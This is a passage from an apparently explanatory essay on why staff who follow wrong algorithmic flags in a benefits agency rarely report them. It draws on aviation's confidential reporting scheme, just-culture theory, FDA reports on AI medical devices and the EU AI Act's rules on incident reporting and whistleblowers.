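Employers cannot escape liability by delegating the work. As Montgomery notes, an employer is liable for a discriminatory result whether it built the screening tool or bought it. If an applicant sues both the employer and Workday, the employer is in an awkward position, because evidence that its recruiters reviewed everyone independently would help Workday, while evidence that they relied on the scores would help the applicant against both companies. The employer and the developer can agree by contract who bears the cost, but that agreement doesn't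 bind the applicant.

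## Reporting errors and disagreements with the system

The rules on blame and compensation matter only once somebody notices a mistake. In the benefits agency, the officer who followed a wrong flag is often the person best placed to notice the error, but she has good reasons not to report it.

### Mistakes that look like normal work

When an officer sets a flag aside because the payslips match the claimant's declaration, the software logs a departure from its advice. Her supervisor may ask about it, and an analyst can count such cases and tell the developer that the system handles late wages badly. If she follows the same flag, the file shows that she agreed with the system, just as it would if the flag were right. The agency will probably learn of the mistake only if the claimant complains. Officers also follow the system when they keep paying wrong claims it missed, such as the 40 in the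 earlier example, but those claimants have no reason to complain because the mistake is in their favour.

An agency that learns only from cases where officers depart from the system's advice can also misjudge the system's weaknesses. Suppose ten flags are wrong because of late wages, which the payslips reveal, and ten because an employer confused two workers with the same name. Officers catch eight of the first kind and one of the second. The log then contains nine wrong flags, eight of them about late wages, so the developer fixes late wages, even though nine of the 11 errors that officers missed involved mistaken identity.

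Hospitals face a milder version of this problem. According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, published in 2025, hospital incident reporting is based on the assumption that near misses, which staff catch before they do harm, have the same causes as harmful incidents. That assumption is doubtful where a person checks a system's output, because she can catch only the mistakes she can see from the file.

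### Reporting culture and just culture

The psychologist James Reason described two conditions for learning from mistakes in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). In a **reporting culture**, people are willing to report their own errors and near misses. Few will do so if they expect punishment, so a reporting culture depends on a **just culture**, in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but know that recklessness will have consequences. Reason did not want a complete amnesty, which he thought staff would find unconvincing.

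An officer who reads the payslips but mistakes March for April has made an honest mistake, but an officer who writes "I reviewed the file" sixty times a day without opening any files is being dishonest. For cases in between, James Reason recommended asking whether a colleague with the same training would have acted the same way in those circumstances.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that no clear line between honest mistakes and recklessness exists in advance. Somebody draws it afterwards, so it matters who draws it. If the manager who assigned an officer sixty files a day decides whether the officer was reckless, he has an interest in saying yes. An agency would do better to give the decision to a panel that includes other officers and somebody from outside the manager's department.

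### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident and told their own company, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme the next year. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how it works. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and has no power to punish them. NASA stamps the strip that carries the reporter's name, returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA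 does not ask for the reports and may not use them to penalise anyone. NASA (2021) describes the system as voluntary, confidential, independent and non-punitive.

If the FAA hears about a violation in another way, it can still find the pilot at fault. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
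- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The scheme's confidentiality does not cover reports of accidents or crimes. NASA passes these to the authorities with the names attached, so the scheme mainly protects people who report near misses and violations that hurt nobody.

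In Europe, Regulation 376/2014 makes some reports compulsory and restricts how employers and authorities may use them. An employer generally may not penalise staff because of a report. *Protection of the information source*, the UK's retained version of the regulation's Article 16, removes that protection for wilful misconduct. The protection is also lost where someone seriously disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional responsibility, causing foreseeable damage or seriously compromising safety. Each organisation must adopt its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives.

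The European Commission reviewed the regulation five years after it entered into force and credited it with more and better reports, but described difficulties in putting just culture into practice. The longer text on EU Monitor adds that readers of a report can sometimes identify the people involved from the circumstances, especially in small organisations.

It is hard to say how much reporting has improved air safety. Fatal airline accidents have become far rarer since 1975, but the FAA also required ground-proximity warnings after the TWA crash, and aircraft and training improved. Counting reports doesn't settle the question, because a rise can mean either more danger or more honest reporting. When Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in hospital units in the 1990s, the better-led units recorded more of them, apparently because their staff were more willing to speak up. Reporting alone is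 not enough. *The SAFE Loop* cites a study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, which found preventable harm in 7% of stays after decades of work on patient safety.

### Reporting a mistake one has already defended

Suppose the officer followed a flag in May, stopped a payment and wrote a careful note justifying it. In June she learns that the wages were late and the claim was correct. Reporting this would give her manager evidence against her own note, whereas reporting a wrong flag that she had departed from would have made her look careful. The duty to justify decisions therefore discourages officers from reporting the errors they followed, and these are the reports the agency lacks. Officers are blamed less for following a wrong flag than for departing from a correct one, but even mild blame gives them a reason not to report.

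This incentive can be strong. Let *q* be the chance that somebody else discovers the mistake, and *B* the blame the officer then faces. If she stays silent, she faces *qB* on average. If reporting the mistake halves the blame, she faces *B*/2, so she gains by reporting only if *q* is above 50%. This threshold doesn't depend on *B*, so doubling the penalty for mistakes would not lead to more reports. If *q* were 5%, the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal, reporting would have to reduce the blame by more than 95% for her to gain from it.

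Some officers will report anyway, but the American aviation scheme does not rely on that. A report to NASA does the pilot almost no harm, since the FAA never sees it, and it can remove the penalty if the FAA learns of the violation another way. So reporting is the safer choice even if the FAA is unlikely to find out.

### Making it easier to report

An agency could copy the separation between NASA and the FAA by sending reports to a small unit that has no part in discipline or promotion. But the unit can't delete every identifying detail, because a claimant whose payment was wrongly stopped needs his money back, and his file names the officer who stopped it. Confidentiality can protect her only partly, so the agency also needs a rule, like the European one, against using her report to punish her.

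She still owes the claimant an accurate account of the decision, including that it was wrong. But her explanation of how she came to make the mistake can stay confidential. She may, for instance, have stopped opening payslips after lunch because she was behind. The agency needs to know this so it can change the workload, but the claimant can challenge the decision without it.

Reporting also takes time, so the agency has to count it as part of an officer's work. An officer with 7.5 minutes per file who spends 15 minutes on a report falls two files behind. The people who read the reports need time too. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, a 2025 study of hospital staff, found that unit managers with several other duties often do this job. Some compiled statistics by hand because the software was slow and poorly designed.

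The agency should also accept reports of disagreement, for example from an officer who doubts a flag but can't show that it is wrong. A second reader should review each such report before the agency stops the payment. Otherwise the agency would be collecting evidence that it stops payments despite its staff's doubts, and officers would soon learn not to mention those doubts.

### Auditing followed cases

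People can report only the mistakes they notice. To find the others, the agency has to re-examine a random sample of the cases in which staff followed the system's advice.

If 2% of followed cases are wrong, the chance that a random case is right is 0.98. The chance that 150 random cases include at least one wrong one is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every mistake. If she recognises only half, she will find them at a rate of 1%, and 150 files give her only a 78% chance of finding any. Rarer mistakes also require more files:

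| Share of followed cases that are wrong | Mistakes the auditor recognises | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at 20 minutes a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | About 150 | 50 hours |
| 2% | Half | About 300 | 100 hours |
| 0.43%, as among the unflagged claims in the earlier example | All | About 700 | 233 hours |

Fifty hours is less than seven working days for one officer, which most agencies could afford a few times a year.

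An audit of 150 files is better at revealing kinds of mistake than at measuring how common they are. If it finds three mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. If it finds none, the overall rate is probably below 2%, but the rate for a small group may still be higher. Suppose one followed case in ten concerns somebody with several employers. The audit will include about 15 such cases, and if 2% of that group's cases are wrong, it has only a 26% chance of finding a mistake among them. An agency worried about such a group should sample it separately.

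Like any second reader, the auditor should form her own view before she sees the flag or the officer's decision. The file may still mislead her. If an employer confused two workers, the wage report will look as convincing to her as it did to the officer, so for some cases she has to telephone the employer or write to the claimant.

Audits also change the officer's calculation. If she knows that somebody may re-examine the cases in which she followed the system's advice, *q* rises, and so does the advantage of reporting first.

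### What existing channels show about AI errors

Medicine has the best-established channels for reporting faulty products, but the reports contain little about doctors who followed wrong advice. In the United States, medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

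Two types of product, blood glucose monitors and machines that identify microbes, accounted for 594 of those reports. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, which is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, where the four largest product types accounted for 82%. They warn that a company with many reports may be more diligent about reporting.

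The reports often lacked details an investigator would want. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Only two reports were classified as deaths. Both concerned users of the glucose monitor, and neither suggested that the device had caused the death.

The FDA form's categories of malfunction, injury and death also fit algorithmic errors poorly. A model that works as designed but performs badly on one hospital's patients has not obviously malfunctioned, and a doctor who agrees with its wrong output may see nothing to report.

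In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the FDA's database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices and found no reports or notices for 826. A device without reports may still be unsafe, since 22 of those 826 were recalled, accounting for just over half of the 43 recalls in the study.

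The most common problems among the recalled devices were with how people used them, affecting 12 devices. Ren and colleagues say that such problems triggered recalls most often, but their data show only that the two occurred together, and the category doesn't show whether a doctor relied on a wrong output. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study of devices cleared up to July 2023, found adverse event reports for 5.2% of devices and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. This may be because AI devices are safer or because their errors are harder to recognise, and the figures don't show which.

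Hospitals' own incident systems could in principle fill the gap, since staff can describe what they saw on the screen and what they did next. But a doctor who never realised the advice was wrong will not file a report there either.

### Serious incidents and whistleblowers under the AI Act

The EU will require reports of the worst errors. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the developer of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* lists what counts:

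- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm can be indirect, so it still counts when a person acted on the system's recommendation. Infor's *AI popełniła poważny błąd* adds that investigators may then have to work out who saw the output, how they understood it and what they did. One wrongly stopped payment might not qualify, but flags that discriminated against disabled claimants probably would.

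The developer must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or disrupted infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The developer must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. These deadlines start only when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so they don't cover a mistake that everyone took for normal work.

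The Omnibus, as published by the Council of the EU (2026), keeps 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, which requires developers to report serious incidents. Like the right to an explanation in Article 86, this duty probably has little effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, which for benefits systems means December 2027. The deployer's duty under Article 26 to tell the developer about serious incidents starts only then, so a developer might meanwhile have to report incidents that no deployer has to tell it about. Under the Omnibus, some reports also go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly where one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it.

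The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

Article 87 protects people who report breaches of the Act by applying the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to their reports. It applies from 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus left unchanged. The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work and reasonably believe that their information is true. An employer may not dismiss or demote them for reporting the breach through the proper channels. If it dismisses or demotes someone who has made such a report, it must prove that it had another reason.

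This would help an officer who reports that her agency gives nobody the time or authority to oversee its flags. But the Omnibus postponed the agency's duty to provide that oversight, so for now she would probably have to rely on another law that the directive already covers, such as data protection law. This would do little for an officer who wants to report her own honest mistake, because such a mistake usually breaks no rule in the Act.

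### What the claimant is owed

A man who lost his rent money may object that a scheme to protect the officer denies him justice. He may want her to face consequences, and he may fear that a confidential report contains the evidence he needs to win compensation.

The second worry is more serious, but only the officer's account of her own conduct would stay confidential. He and a court could still see the payslips, the flag, the logs and her original reasons, and he could get his money back without proving she was at fault. Hospitals have tried something similar. *Adverse event reporting in healthcare*, published in 2026, describes Canadian guidelines under which staff should explain to patients what happened and how the investigation will continue. Hospitals can reimburse some expenses without admitting legal liability.

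It is harder to say whether the officer should also suffer. Dekker suggests asking who was hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it, before asking which rule somebody broke. Punishing her may also hurt other claimants by discouraging honest reports, since one report about late wages could lead the agency to dozens of people who are owed money. But the man would be giving up something for the benefit of strangers, and he need not find this argument convincing.

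Aviation avoids much of this conflict by leaving accidents out of its confidential scheme. A benefits agency can't do the same, because nearly every wrong flag that stops a payment has already cost somebody money. Instead, the agency could protect the officer only if she reports the mistake within a few days of discovering it. The agency would then have to restore the payment and tell the claimant in writing what went wrong.
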